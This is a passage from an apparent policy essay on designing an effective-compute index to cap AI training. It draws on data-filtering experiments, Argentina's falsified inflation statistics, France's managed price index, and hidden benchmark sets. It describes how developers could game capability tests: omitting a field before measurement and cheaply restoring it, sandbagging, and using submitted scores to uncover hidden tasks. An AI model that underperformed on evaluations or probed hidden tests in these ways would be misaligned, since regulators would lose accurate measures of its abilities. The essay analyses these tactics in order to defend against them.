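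The loss may also be temporary. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. In the most expensive case, restoring the lost performance took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $80. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is less than half a percent of the original training compute.

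The recovery may be less complete for language models, as O'Brien and colleagues found, but attempting it is inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one of those 305-million-token runs at about $50 for somebody who already has suitable data. Restoring a field in a leading model would take more compute because the model is bigger, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, about 400 times the most that the protein models needed.

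So a developer could leave a field out of training, submit the model for measurement, and add the field afterwards. The developer would go without those abilities for a few months but keep the higher cap for a year. Restoring the abilities takes little training, which also helps an auditor find out what a submitted model could easily learn.

### Which tasks are costly to neglect

All of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. None tested removing the ability to plan, check an argument or find an error in a large program, so the evidence that these skills are harder to separate from other abilities is indirect.

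O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with other groups' attempts to make models less toxic by filtering out toxic text, which did not work reliably. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents", but not for general tendencies. Reasoning is probably more like those tendencies, because models can learn it from mathematics, programs, legal arguments and much else, not just from a small set of documents that could be left out. This inference extends their hypothesis, which is itself unproven.

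In the two largest sizes of the protein models, filtering out viral proteins harmed predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of how stable it is. Maiwald and colleagues think that what a model learns from other proteins may carry over better to some kinds of prediction than to others. It is hard to remove an ability by filtering out one source of data when a model can learn it from many others.

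The cost of neglecting task j can be written as

cost = v_j + Σ (s_ij × v_i)

where v_j is what customers pay for a unit of ability at task j, s_ij is how much ability i falls when ability j falls by one unit, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. In the medical experiments, s was about a third for biology and close to zero for general subjects. For finding errors in large programs, it might be high for almost everything that software customers buy, but nobody has measured it.

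| Kind of task | Cost of neglect | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from a narrow field, answered from memory | Low, with some damage to neighbouring fields | Filtering experiments |
| Work in a rare programming language | Low | One filtering experiment |
| Broad multiple-choice exams | Low, if the developer only skips preparation | Experiments on test preparation |
| Advanced mathematics | Uncertain, perhaps moderate | Differences between companies' models |
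| Reasoning from documents in the prompt | Probably high | Filtered models' good results with the text supplied |
| Long software and office tasks | Probably high | What customers pay for, and the link between general ability and time horizons |

Broad exams belong near the top because a developer can skip the kind of test preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied without changing the training its customers depend on.

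It is less clear whether a developer can hold down mathematics scores without losing other abilities. Claude models did well at agentic work without being exceptional at advanced mathematics, so the two can be separated to some extent. But training a model to reason through mathematical problems may also improve its programming, so a firm that dropped this training altogether might lose much more than its mathematics scores.

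Developers would lose the most by neglecting long agentic tasks, mainly because customers buy models to do them. A developer that sells a model to write and test software for hours at a time can't avoid training it to do so, and a basket built from similar work would reflect most of the improvement. The keeper would still have to choose the details of the tasks carefully. Roland and colleagues' models did worse in Lisp but stayed close to normal on other material, including more common programming languages. A developer could therefore lose little by neglecting long programming tasks that use an obscure language or depend on an unusual software package, even though it would lose a lot by neglecting programming in general.

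This is a problem for a basket meant to track danger. Tests of virology or nuclear physics are close to what worries the regulator, but their scores are among the easiest to hold down because the knowledge sits in relatively few documents and most customers never ask for it. Hacking scores are probably harder to hold down without losing other abilities, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity result doesn't contradict this, because they removed papers about the subject and measured how well models predicted the text of similar papers, and even models with equal pretraining loss can differ in ability.

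A keeper who wants biology in the basket could supply the relevant papers and test whether the model can use them to design an experiment or find a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed close to normally when given the text, so leaving biology out of training would lower such a score much less than it lowers a score on remembered facts. But the test would measure less of what the model knows unaided, which matters if the danger comes from people who wouldn't know which papers to supply. It also wouldn't protect against sandbagging, even if neglecting the task in training would badly weaken the model's other abilities.

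## Argentina and France: governments that held down a price index

A consumer price index is the closest thing governments already have to an effective-compute index. Statisticians combine the prices of a weighted basket of goods into one number, and laws and contracts tie wages, pensions and debts to it. A government that has to pay more when the number rises has a reason to keep it low. Argentina's government kept it low from 2007 by taking over the statistics office. In 1956 and 1957, France's government instead held down the prices of goods in the basket, while the statisticians still computed the index honestly.

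### Why Argentina wanted a low figure

Argentina's economy recovered quickly after its collapse in 2001 and 2002, and by 2005 annual inflation had reached 12.3%, according to *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016). President Néstor Kirchner's government did not want to give up its expansionary policies, so in 2006 it tried price controls and public boycotts of some retailers instead.

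Lower official inflation also reduced Argentina's interest payments. MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008) reports that bonds tied to growth and inflation made up almost half of the country's foreign debt. The lower figures helped the government resist wage demands and made for a calmer handover in December 2007, when Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, succeeded him.

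The economist Alberto Cavallo doubts that the government held down the index mainly to save money. In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) mentions the savings on bonds and the tax revenue that the federal government could avoid sharing with the provinces by budgeting for low inflation, but he considers these gains negligible beside the damage to the economy. He thinks it more likely that the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation in 2007 that it believed was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie.

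An index keeper could get stuck in the same way. In the earlier example, where efficiency triples each year and the index shows it doubling, correcting the error after three years would cut the cap by a factor of 3.4 overnight. A keeper who had let the error build up would have to explain that cut to every developer, and would be tempted to put it off for another year.

### The takeover of the statistics office

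Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, collected prices from shops whose identities the law kept secret. In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, tried to get the protected data. According to a complaint that the Argentine newspaper La Voz describes, he ordered Graciela Bevacqua, who then ran the consumer price index, to name the shops so that he could "visit" them, and she refused, citing the secrecy law. An official with that list could put pressure on only the shops whose prices went into the index.

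The government also wanted changes in method. Cavallo and colleagues report that it asked INDEC to substitute products automatically, so that items with fast-rising prices would carry less weight. It also asked staff to use prices from the official price-control lists even if the shops didn't have those goods for sale. Bevacqua told The Economist (*The price of cooking the books*, 2012) that Moreno had tried to make her drop decimals instead of rounding them. Dropping the decimal would cut a monthly rate of 1.9%, which compounds to 25.3% a year, to 1%, which compounds to 12.7%.

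In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), the outline of the prosecution's closing argument at Moreno's trial, lists the office's running estimates of that month's inflation. The estimate was 1.5% in the first week and 2.1% in the second and third, but the third week's figure became 1.5% after Paglieri arrived. By the fourth week the government had pushed aside Bevacqua and another senior statistician, and the estimate was 1.1%. The prosecutors also cite testimony about patches and caps in the software that calculated the index.

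INDEC published its first manipulated monthly figure in February. That month the government formally dismissed Bevacqua and gave her job to Paglieri. From February to June the official monthly inflation rate never rose above 0.8%. In September INDEC altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it. It also stopped releasing some of its detailed series and announced changes in method without ever disclosing what they were.

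Ana María Edwin, who was running INDEC by 2012, defended to The Economist the agency's practice of removing a product from the basket when its price shot up. She said poor people would stop buying it. Any price index needs rules for changes in what people buy, but a rule that removes whatever rises fastest will keep the reading low in almost any conditions. The equivalent for a task basket would be to retire each task as soon as models improved sharply at it. A keeper could justify this by saying the task had become too easy.

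Argentina's official inflation rate for 2007 was 8.5%. In January 2008, a group of displaced INDEC staff announced their own estimate outside the agency's building. MercoPress reports that they calculated 19.1% for the first nine months from data they trusted and, using projections for the last quarter, estimated 22% to 26% for the full year. Private firms and unions estimated 15% to 20%. These estimates varied widely, but even the lowest was nearly twice the official figure.

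### How the deception came to light

The INDEC staff who had compiled the price index were the first to expose the false figures. Employees demonstrated every month from February 2007, and former staff described what they had seen. Provincial statistics offices kept publishing inflation rates well above the national one until federal pressure led many of them to stop. According to Cavallo, seven provinces gave up their own estimates within a short period.

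Private economists published estimates too. In February 2011 Moreno demanded to see their methods, and most refused. He fined some of them 500,000 pesos each, and in September the government sent letters threatening criminal prosecution. El Cronista reports that appeal courts later annulled fines on several consultancies, including Bevacqua's. Meanwhile, opposition members of Congress, whom the constitution protected from prosecution, had begun to publish a monthly average of the private estimates.

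The government's other figures didn't fit its inflation rate either, since it is hard to make every related number agree with a false one. In late 2012 the consumer price index showed annual inflation of about 10%, but the GDP deflator, which is used to remove price rises from growth figures, showed about 20%. Cavallo and colleagues explain that a deflator of 10% would have implied real growth of more than 15%, which was implausible. The government also raised the minimum wage by roughly 25% in both 2011 and 2012.

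### An index built from supermarket websites

Critics could object that estimates by dismissed staff and private consultants came from small samples or from people with a grievance. Cavallo's study answered both objections. The Billion Prices Project, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote software that visited supermarket websites every day and recorded the price of every product on sale. The software collected prices in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela from October 2007 to March 2011, covering an average of about 20,750 products per retailer. The researchers ran the collection from abroad, so the Argentine government couldn't interfere with it.

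Cavallo built the index in steps. For each category of goods, such as milk, the first step was to average the day's price changes:

change in category j = geometric mean of (price today ÷ price yesterday)

Multiplying these daily changes together gives an index I_j for the category. The overall index weights the categories as the official one does:

supermarket index = Σ (w_j × I_j) ÷ Σ w_j

where w_j is the category's weight in the official consumer price index. (The Venezuelan data had no usable categories, so Cavallo took a simple average there.) The comparison was with the food, drink and household parts of the official index, which made up between 28% and 49% of the national basket where the supermarkets operated.

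| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The online and official averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia, although the two Brazilian series didn't rise and fall together well. Cavallo attributes that to using a supermarket with only 15% of the market, in a city that made up 17% of the national index. The other four countries make the Argentine gap convincing because the same method reproduced their official inflation, both where it was low and where it was very high. A general fault in online prices is therefore unlikely to explain a discrepancy in one country.

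Cavallo also tested explanations specific to Argentina. Prices from a second supermarket, which had richer customers, gave a similar result, and so did an index of only the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. Cavallo then rebuilt, product by product, the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose by 91% online and 31% in the official data. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, online food prices jumped, while the official cost of the same basket barely moved.

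The official series understated inflation but still rose and fell with the online series, and the monthly correlation between them was higher than in any of the other four countries. An index built from a third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official one. Cavallo suspects that somebody was altering the totals at the end of the calculation, where only a few staff would see them, rather than thousands of individual prices. Former staff describe tampering with individual items, but much of their account concerns early 2007, before Cavallo's data begin. INDEC may have used both methods.

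A captured index keeper could understate efficiency gains in the same way. If the keeper reported only a third of each year's gain on a logarithmic scale, a true multiplier of 3 would be published as 3^(1/3), or 1.44. After three years, the true cumulative multiplier would be 27 and the published one 3. A cap that started at 10^25 FLOP would then stand at 3.3 × 10^24 instead of 3.7 × 10^23, and a developer at the cap could use nine times the effective compute the law intended. The published series would still speed up and slow down with real progress, so anyone who checked only its timing would find nothing wrong.

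The error also affected other statistics, including Argentina's poverty rate. In early 2011 the rate was 9.9% using the official cost of living and 25.9% using Cavallo's prices.

### What people did with a figure they distrusted

In surveys, the inflation that households expected soon followed the unofficial estimates. To test whether people were ignoring the official figure or correcting it, Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment with about 3,100 Argentines in December 2012. They told each person that annual inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source, and then asked what the person thought it really was. All the figures were genuine, and the higher official ones came from statistics such as the GDP deflator and wage growth. A control group, given no figure, answered 28.3% on average.

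| Figure the respondents saw | Average belief, official source | Average belief, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents who saw an official inflation rate of 10% ended up with almost the same beliefs about inflation as those who saw an unofficial rate of 20%, and an official 20% had much the same effect as an unofficial 30%. The official rate had been about ten points below unofficial estimates for years, and respondents were in effect adding the difference back. The sample was richer and better educated than the population, so other Argentines may have corrected the figures less well.

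In the researchers' model, a person's new belief is a weighted average of three numbers:

new belief = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂) × old belief + ω₁ × unofficial figure + ω₂ × (official figure − suspected bias)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are larger for more reliable figures, and the suspected bias is negative if the person thinks the official figure is too low. The correction works only as long as people have a fair idea of the bias, and Argentines could learn its size because unofficial figures existed. The manipulation may also have backfired. Raising the unofficial figure from 20% to 30% moved beliefs by 5.9 points, while lowering it from 20% to 10% moved them by only 2.5.

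A legal formula can't correct an official figure that people know is wrong. An Argentine saver might have known that true inflation was 20%, but an inflation-linked bond still paid according to the official index. Between October 2007 and March 2011, Cavallo's supermarket index more than doubled while the official equivalent rose by 35%, so a payment tied to the official index would have ended up about a third smaller than one tied to Cavallo's. Similarly, under an index-adjusted cap, developers could legally train up to the published limit even if every expert knew that the multiplier was too low.

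### Censure, emergency and trial

Outside pressure was slow to improve the index. In 2010 the government agreed to repair its statistics with help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF found little improvement and formally censured Argentina in February 2013. INDEC introduced a new index in January 2014. Its monthly readings were close to the unofficial estimates at first, but within a few months they were lower again.

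The manipulation ended only when the government changed. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy Moreno had fined, to run INDEC. Bevacqua returned as technical director. Todesca compared the office to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. The government declared an emergency in the national statistical system by decree. In January 2016 Bevacqua said a new index would take eight months to prepare. A similar gap would be awkward for a training cap, because the law would have to specify which limit applies while no index is available.

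The criminal case took much longer. MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) reports that a court barred Moreno from public office for six years and gave him a three-year sentence that he did not have to serve in prison. The court also convicted Paglieri and acquitted two lower-ranking employees. An appeal court upheld Moreno's conviction in May 2025. The offences were abuse of authority and the destruction of public records (Cholila Online, 2025).

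Prosecutors had also charged Moreno with falsifying official publications. He pointed out that the court had not convicted him of tampering with the statistics, and claimed that the figures had been accurate. El Cronista reports that an appeal court had earlier endorsed INDEC's measurements for the second time, after a holder of inflation-linked bonds sued. The economic evidence against the figures is very strong, but neither the bondholder's lawsuit nor Moreno's conviction established in law that they were false. A treaty that let states challenge an effective-compute index only by proving falsification in court might therefore protect a captured keeper for years.

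### The postponed basket of 2026

INDEC regained much of its credibility under Todesca and then under Marco Lavagna, who became its head in December 2019. Lavagna resigned on 2 February 2026, eight days before INDEC was due to publish the first reading of an updated price index. Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the new index within hours of the resignation, which he attributed to a disagreement about timing.

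The existing basket dates from 2004 and includes fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026). The update would have used a household survey from 2017 and 2018 and raised the weight of utilities such as electricity, gas and water from 9.4% to 14.5%. President Javier Milei's government was raising utility charges quickly, so many people expected the new basket to show higher inflation.

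Caputo said that he and Milei had always wanted to wait until the fall in inflation was fully consolidated before making the change, and that switching earlier could have led to speculation that the government was manipulating the figures. Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* also reports his argument that people might credit any further fall in inflation to the new method instead of the economy. MercoPress (2026) quotes him as saying the change made "virtually no difference".

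INDEC's history makes the worry about credibility reasonable, but postponing the change on the day the chief statistician resigned raised the same suspicion. In its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), the American Statistical Association accused the government of again interfering with official statistics.

The new basket was still on hold in December 2026. In September a government spokesman, Adrián Ravier, conceded that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. Caputo's original condition may also take a long time to meet. *El Gobierno admite que la inflación bajará más lento* (Fernández Nadale, 2026) reports that the government had moved its target date for single-digit annual inflation to 2029. Prices rose 2.2% in October 2026, according to Canal 26's *Tras el 2,2% de octubre, el INDEC se prepara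 para difundir* (2026).

The consultancy Qualy estimated in August that cumulative inflation since December 2023 would have been 344.3% with the new weights, 15.5 percentage points above the official figure based on the old basket, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. Carrillo (2026), in *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor*, attributes the difference to the heavier weight on services.

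Fifteen points is a small difference when prices had more than quadrupled on either measure. The price level would have been 4.44 times its starting value instead of 4.29 times, a difference of under 4%. In Cavallo's data, the online price level was almost 50% above the official one after three and a half years.

The postponement also differs in kind from the earlier deception. None of the critics' estimates implies that INDEC altered a price or a total. The old weights are known, so Qualy could work out what the new ones would have shown, which nobody could do with Moreno's undisclosed methods. The delay is still a problem, because ministers who benefited from a lower reading decided when to replace the basket. In December 2026 Agustín Salvia, director of a poverty research centre at the Catholic University of Argentina, complained that INDEC was "like a secretariat" rather than autonomous,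 according to the headline of Ámbito's *Agustín Salvia cuestionó la metodología del INDEC*.

An effective-compute index could go wrong in the same quiet way. Postponing updates to an ageing basket could keep the multiplier low without anybody steering a model or falsifying a score. The simplest protection is to set update dates in law before anyone knows which way a new basket would move the cap.

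### France's 213 articles

A French law of 1952 tied the minimum wage to a price index of 213 articles. The wage had to go up once the index rose by 5%, which in the mid-1950s meant a rise from 142 to 149.1. As prices climbed in 1956 and 1957, the government of Guy Mollet tried to keep the index below 149.1. It concentrated price freezes, subsidies and tax cuts on goods in the index.

The statisticians recorded the prices that shops actually charged and combined them correctly. The published index was therefore an accurate measure of what the 213 articles cost, but it became a worse guide to the cost of living in general. If articles with 40% of the weight stay at the same price and everything else goes up by 8%, the index rises by

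0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 8% = 4.8%

and the minimum wage stays where it is.

A government with a limited subsidy budget can lower a price index most by subsidizing goods whose weight in the index is large relative to what the country spends on them. A developer who wants a low effective-compute reading has a similar incentive to neglect tasks that have a large weight in the basket but matter little to customers.

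The 5% trigger increased the temptation to hold down the index. When the index stood just under 149.1, lowering the reading by a fraction of a point could postpone an entire wage rise. A cap that follows the multiplier continuously avoids this problem, because a small error in the reading changes the cap only slightly. If the keeper lowered the cap only when the multiplier had doubled, developers would have a strong reason to hold back just before that point.

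The French government held the index down only temporarily. The minimum wage rose in the summer of 1957, and Parliament tied later increases to a new index of 179 articles.

Argentina later tried something similar while also publishing false statistics. In February 2013 the government froze the prices of hundreds of supermarket products, choosing goods with a large weight in the consumer price index and retailers with large market shares. Cavallo and colleagues compared products at one large chain during the freeze. The prices of controlled products had risen by 1.9% over the previous year, and those of other products by 21.7%.

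PriceStats, a private company that grew out of the Billion Prices Project, was publishing an independent inflation rate based on online prices at the time. Its figure fell from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May, while households' inflation expectations stayed near 30%. The company had no reason to help the government, but it took most of its prices from the same big retailers that the freeze covered. So an outside index can expose a keeper who falsifies results and still miss deliberate management of the basket, if it samples much the same things as the official index.

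### What carries over to a compute index

The French case is closer to how developers could game an effective-compute index. The list of articles was known, the statisticians were honest, and the government, which stood to lose from a high reading, could change the prices they measured. Checking the statisticians' work would have found no error, so the remedy has to come from how the basket is chosen or from measuring what is outside it.

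A subsidy costs the government money for as long as it lasts, and the bill tends to grow as the market price moves away from the controlled one, whereas a developer saves money when it stops preparing its models for an exam. The French policy also benefited shoppers, since the listed goods really were cheaper, but a model's poor exam scores benefit only those who want a higher cap.

INDEC is an example of capture, in which an interested party takes control of the body that does the measuring. The secrecy of the shop list depended on an official who was willing to refuse a minister's demands, and the government removed her. Rules that protect a basket from developers, such as keeping its tasks secret, would do little to stop a government that appoints the index keeper and wants a higher cap for its own companies. The keeper would need a fixed term and a budget that no single government controls.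 Even then, if two states dominated the treaty, it might be hard to find a keeper whom neither could influence.

Argentina also shows the value of an outside index, especially one whose publisher the government can't fine. But Cavallo could collect prices from public websites. Anyone checking an effective-compute index would need access to the models and reliable figures for their training compute, and developers often keep both private. Cavallo also showed that the method worked in four other countries. A worldwide cap would have a single index, so there might be no trustworthy index to compare it with.

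Outsiders could recognise Argentina's figures as false partly because economists broadly agree on how to measure inflation. Independent estimates for 2007 ran from 15% to 26%, so the official 8.5% was clearly too low. Honest estimates of the yearly efficiency multiplier, however, run from 3 to 60. If the true figure were 10, a captured keeper could publish 3.5 and cite respectable studies in its defence. Until researchers narrow that range, outside estimates will expose only very large falsehoods.

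The people harmed by an understated efficiency multiplier would also be harder to organise than those harmed by understated inflation. Argentina's unions needed accurate inflation figures to bargain over wages, and bondholders lost money whenever the official rate was too low, so both had reasons to challenge it. An understated multiplier benefits every developer under the cap, including those with the most expertise to notice the error. It endangers the general public, who have no wage claim or bond that would regularly draw their attention to it.

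## Hidden and rotating baskets

The French government could hold down its price index in 1957 because it knew which 213 articles counted. An index keeper could try to keep developers from having that knowledge. With a hidden basket, developers see the exact tasks only after the test, or never. With a rotating basket, the keeper replaces tasks on a schedule, so what developers learn about them soon goes out of date. Schools and AI testers already use both methods, mostly to stop people scoring too high. The methods give less protection against a developer who wants to score low.

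### Announced and unannounced tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks when a teacher should tell pupils what an exam will cover, and starts with the problem of deterring speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is $100. If they announce which 10 miles they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 90. If they keep it secret, a speeding driver has a one-in-ten chance of a fine on every mile, or an average fine of $10 a mile. That is enough to make a driver who values speeding at $5 a mile slow down on the whole road, so secrecy works better on this driver than an announcement. A driver who values speeding at $20 a mile would still speed the whole way, so an announcement works better.

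An exam that covers m topics out of n works the same way. Let R be the reward for knowing a tested topic and c the effort of learning one. If the teacher announces the topics, a pupil learns those m topics as long as R is greater than c. If the teacher keeps them secret, the pupil learns all n topics when

(m ÷ n) × R > c

and otherwise learns none. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult, because a reward spread over the whole syllabus would be too thin to move them.

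An index keeper wants developers to do less holding down of a model's performance in a domain (a field of tasks, such as virology or contract law). Let c be the cost of doing this in one domain. Suppose the basket covers 5 of 20 domains, and a developer gains $100 million from the looser cap for each basket domain it holds down and nothing for the others.

| Cost of holding down one domain | Known basket | Secret basket |
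|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | Holds down the 5 in the basket | Holds down all 20 |
| $25 million to $100 million | Holds down the 5 in the basket | Holds down none |
| Over $100 million | Holds down none | Holds down none |

Keeping the basket secret stops the steering completely when the cost of steering is in the middle range. When the cost is low, secrecy leaves the index reading just as wrong and the developer's models are weaker in 15 more domains. Secrecy never makes the reading worse, though. A teacher who keeps the exam topics secret may cause a pupil to stop studying altogether, but an index keeper wants developers to stop steering.

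### Five domains out of twenty

In practice some domains cost much more to neglect than others. Suppose a developer can afford to hold down four. If it knows the basket, it picks four of the five domains in it and spoils 80% of the index. If the keeper has drawn the five secretly and at random, each of the developer's four has a one-in-four chance of being in the basket. On average one of them is, which spoils 20%. The chance that none is in the basket is

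C(16, 5) ÷ C(20, 5) = 4,368 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 28%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The next table shows how this affects the cap if the true multiplier is 3 in every domain, a held-down domain is measured at only 1.5, and the index is the geometric mean across domains.

| Held-down domains in the basket | Probability | Reading | Effective compute at the cap, relative to the intended amount |
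|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 47% | 2.61 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.72 | 1.74 |

A developer that knows the basket gets the result in the table's bottom row every time. If the basket is secret, the developer would have to hold down performance in 16 domains to do as well on average.

A keeper with enough money could test all 20 domains, and holding down four would then distort 20% of the index every time. A secret random draw of five gives the same average protection for a quarter of the testing, but it adds random error. Suppose nobody games the index, and methods have improved twofold in ten domains and 4.5-fold in the other ten, or threefold overall. The reading from a random five will typically be about 15% too low or 17% too high, which is slightly more than the error from one held-down domain.

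Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine a different effect of secrecy, which depends on people disliking risk. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their exam would cover. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which of them takes less effort, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants both done about equally well. If x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the tasks, the employer promises to toss a coin between two pay formulas:

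pay = a + b × x₁ + k × b × x₂

pay = a + b × x₂ + k × b × x₁

where k is less than 1. Someone who did only the easier task would earn a lot or a little depending on the coin, so a worker who dislikes risk does some of both. Ederer and colleagues show that no choice of openly announced linear contracts can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

Hiding the weights makes the worker's pay riskier, so the employer has to pay more to compensate. If the employer cares enough about balance between the tasks, hidden weights are still better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, or faces measurement errors that are small or highly correlated. Open weights are better when the worker minds risk too little to do both tasks, or when the employer already knows which task is easier.

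Under an index, a developer who dislikes risk would also spread its effort, which here means holding back performance. Instead of holding down four domains fully, it could hold down all 20 by a fifth as much, and the reading would be 2.61 whichever five the keeper drew. The reading would no longer depend on luck, but the developer's models would be weaker in every domain, including those its customers pay most for. A company planning a data centre around next year's cap might well accept that, but nobody has measured how much developers care about this kind of risk. If they don't care, secrecy only lowers the odds that holding down a domain will affect the reading, as in Lazear's model.

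### Private test sets in practice

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes something close to a hidden basket. It suggests requiring AI companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on serving customers and on safety research. The government would adjust those shares using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, "ideally including some private benchmarks to reduce gameability". Although the measure would set these shares rather than a training cap, companies would have the same reason to score low, and the proposal warns that they might make their models underperform on purpose. It doesn't say who should write or hold the private benchmarks.

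Private test sets for AI models already exist. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which a model has to work out the unstated rule behind a puzzle. Some of the tasks are public. ARC Prize sends others, called "semi-private", to AI companies' servers to test new models, after the companies agree not to keep the data. Only a few trusted parties can see a third, fully private group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private and private sets for the second version of the test have 120 tasks each, and that the semi-private tasks may leak. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy gives donors no access to the hidden tasks.

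Hidden tasks produce lower scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, finds that scores drop by 10% to 20% from public to private tasks, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers reported scores on both.

A private test can still be open to one developer. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 very hard mathematics problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2025, critics objected that OpenAI could see most of them and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math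 benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced its o3 model. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch AI's defence that a verbal agreement ruled out using the materials for training.

The 50-problem holdout was a sensible precaution against inflated scores. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions, so it couldn't train a model on the answers. But a developer that wants a low score can learn from the statements alone which kinds of mathematics the test covers, and so which to neglect.

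ARC Prize and Epoch AI hide questions within a publicly known subject, whereas the 20-domain example hides the subjects themselves. Hiding only the questions does little to prevent steering, because a model whose developer filters virology out of its training data will do badly on virology questions whether or not the developer has seen them.

A filter that screens prompts by subject would lower a model's scores on hidden questions about that subject as well as public ones. Anthropic unintentionally showed how such filters affect scores in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safety filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,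 it scored 93% when a weaker Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

The same release showed how a developer's data policy can block a hidden test. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its private tasks on the model. A keeper that tested models on its own computers would avoid this problem, but it would need a copy of each model.

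### How a hidden basket leaks

A designer can learn about hidden tasks from their scores, even without seeing the tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on hidden data is a fair estimate only if the designer hasn't used earlier scores on the same data to choose what to submit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the first version of the ARC test used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. The organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on those tasks and came to regard this as a substantial risk.

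Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can score well on a hidden test by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that happen to score above average, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers do no better than chance on anything else. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt propose showing a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best, which makes the error grow far more slowly. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that this method can still fail badly when the hidden test is small.

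A steering developer would use the scores to identify the domains in the basket. It could submit variants of one model, each weakened in a single domain, and see which ones score lower. At most 19 variants would reveal all five domains. Blum and Hardt's rule would hide those drops, but the developer could get around this by starting with a weak model and improving it one domain at a time.

The keeper can limit the leak by publishing less. Dwork and colleagues give a general argument that k bits of published results can distinguish at most 2^k cases. There are 15,504 possible baskets, so identifying one for certain takes at least 14 bits. If the keeper published only the index, once a year and rounded to one of 32 values, it would release 5 bits a year, and developers would need at least three years to identify a fixed basket. If the keeper redrew the basket every year, they would have to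 start again each time. But publishing one rounded number a year would also give developers almost no way to check the keeper's work.

### Replacing tasks and linking the baskets

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so testers can limit a model's score to problems newer than its training data. ARC Prize instead releases a new version of its whole test about once a year, which takes a lot of work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the organisation set up its own game studio to build the interactive puzzles for the third version and tested each puzzle on people.

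Scores on new tasks aren't directly comparable with scores on old ones, so the keeper has to link the two baskets, which it can do using models tested on both. It can use a model's score on the old basket to place the model on the ability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, then use the model's score on the new basket to work out how difficult that basket is.

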